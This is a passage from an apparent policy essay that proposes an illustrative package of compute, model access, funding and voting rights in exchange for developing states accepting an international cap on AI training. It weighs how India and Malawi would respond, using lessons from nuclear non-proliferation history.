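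A training cap could adopt that rule with a limit. If a leader broke the agreement, the members it had cheated could train models up to the size of the largest one that leader still used. The leader would lose its advantage, and nobody would go beyond what already existed. Another safeguard could follow the UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States, which lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if Washington gives a neighbour better terms. A similar clause would reassure small states that they would gain nothing by holding out.

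### A sample package

Suppose negotiators wanted a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which latecomers lose most, and let the leaders keep their old models for a time. The package below combines the offers that seem most useful with remedies that fit them. The quantities are only illustrative.

| Offer | When latecomers receive it | If a leader breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in monitored data centers outside the United States and China | Before their own limits begin | The chips stay where they are |
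| Use of the leaders' old closed models at cost, from sealed copies in those data centers | In the first year | The copies keep running |
| A fund of $2 billion a year, from a levy of 1% on the leaders' spending on computing | Every year, with two years paid ahead into escrow | The escrow account pays |
| An end to sales of old closed models, unless both groups of states vote to keep them | After five years | Latecomers may train models of the same size |
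| Half the votes on the cap's limits and on lifting it, and summaries of all monitoring data | From the first day | Any change to the limits is void |

The levy would raise $2 billion if five companies each spent as much as Anthropic now does. At 2025 prices, the chips would be a one-time cost of about $3 billion. These sums are small compared with the leaders' budgets. The leaders would give up much more under the last two offers, because they would lose their exclusive products and their control of the rules.

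The one exception needed for safety would let a technical panel suspend any sealed model that proved dangerous, but the suspension would have to cover every country, including the one that built the model. The June order had that effect only because Anthropic switched off its models for everyone.

Latecomers would then have to divide the chips and the money among themselves. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether states should receive equal shares or shares in proportion to their population. The next table shows both options for the 191 UN members other than the United States and China.

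| | Equal share for each state | Share by population |
|---|---|---|
| India | 520 chips and $10 million a year | 22,000 chips and $450 million a year |
| Malawi | 520 chips and $10 million a year | 340 chips and $7 million a year |

### India

India would have to stop at 10^24 FLOP just as it started training its own large models. Under the population rule, it would receive nearly twice as much money each year as its government now spends on its AI programme, and additional chips equal to more than half the number it already subsidises. Under the equal rule, it would receive almost nothing by its own standards and would probably refuse.

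Indian officials would remember Tarapur. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the reactors there for 30 years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law requiring buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused, the American supply ended, and France took over in 1982. An Indian negotiator would therefore give little weight to a promise of access to AI on American computers, and much more to chips on Indian soil and copies of models that Washington could not switch off.

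The date for ending sales of old models addresses India's 1996 demand for nuclear disarmament by a fixed date. The votes address much of the rest of India's objections, though India might well demand its own permanent seat instead of a share in a group's vote.

India might still prefer to hold out. It did so with the NPT and was rewarded in 2008 with access to civil nuclear trade. Holding out would be harder with AI, because members would refuse to sell India advanced chips and it makes none. But India is a large market with nuclear weapons, and the leaders would be tempted to offer it special terms. The clause on equal terms would help, since any concession to India would also go to all the others, which would make the leaders less willing to grant one.

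India would probably accept this package if the leaders were really prepared to retire their models. Without that term, Indian officials would see it as much like the test ban plus a subsidy.

### Malawi

The cap itself would hardly limit Malawi, since its health ministry needs a cheap model in Chichewa and has no plans to train a large one. Either formula would give it enough chips to run 20 to 30 copies of a large model, which could serve many clinics if they had power and internet access.

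Dennis and colleagues report that 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and they cite a study in which 47% of city dwellers and 12% of rural people had access. They suggest paying first for basic digital infrastructure and for applications that serve development goals, since both are low-risk. Malawi would do better to take its chips as cloud credits and spend its money on electricity and connections. Even then, $7 million to $10 million a year would be a small sum for a country of more than 20 million people.

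A broken promise would hurt Malawi more than India, which could fall back on its own companies. A Malawian ministry that had rebuilt its services around a sealed foreign model would have no replacement. The ministry might do better to use a weaker open-weight model that it could keep for good, and to ask the fund to pay for adapting it, which the MIRI draft would allow.

Malawi has little to bargain with on its own. The leaders need India's signature because India could one day build what the cap forbids, but they don't need Malawi's for that reason. The African states together would have 54 votes in a general conference, and their support would help the founders present the cap as more than a bargain between two powers. Malawi's best chance is to negotiate through that group and to get its money into escrow while the founders are still looking for signatures.
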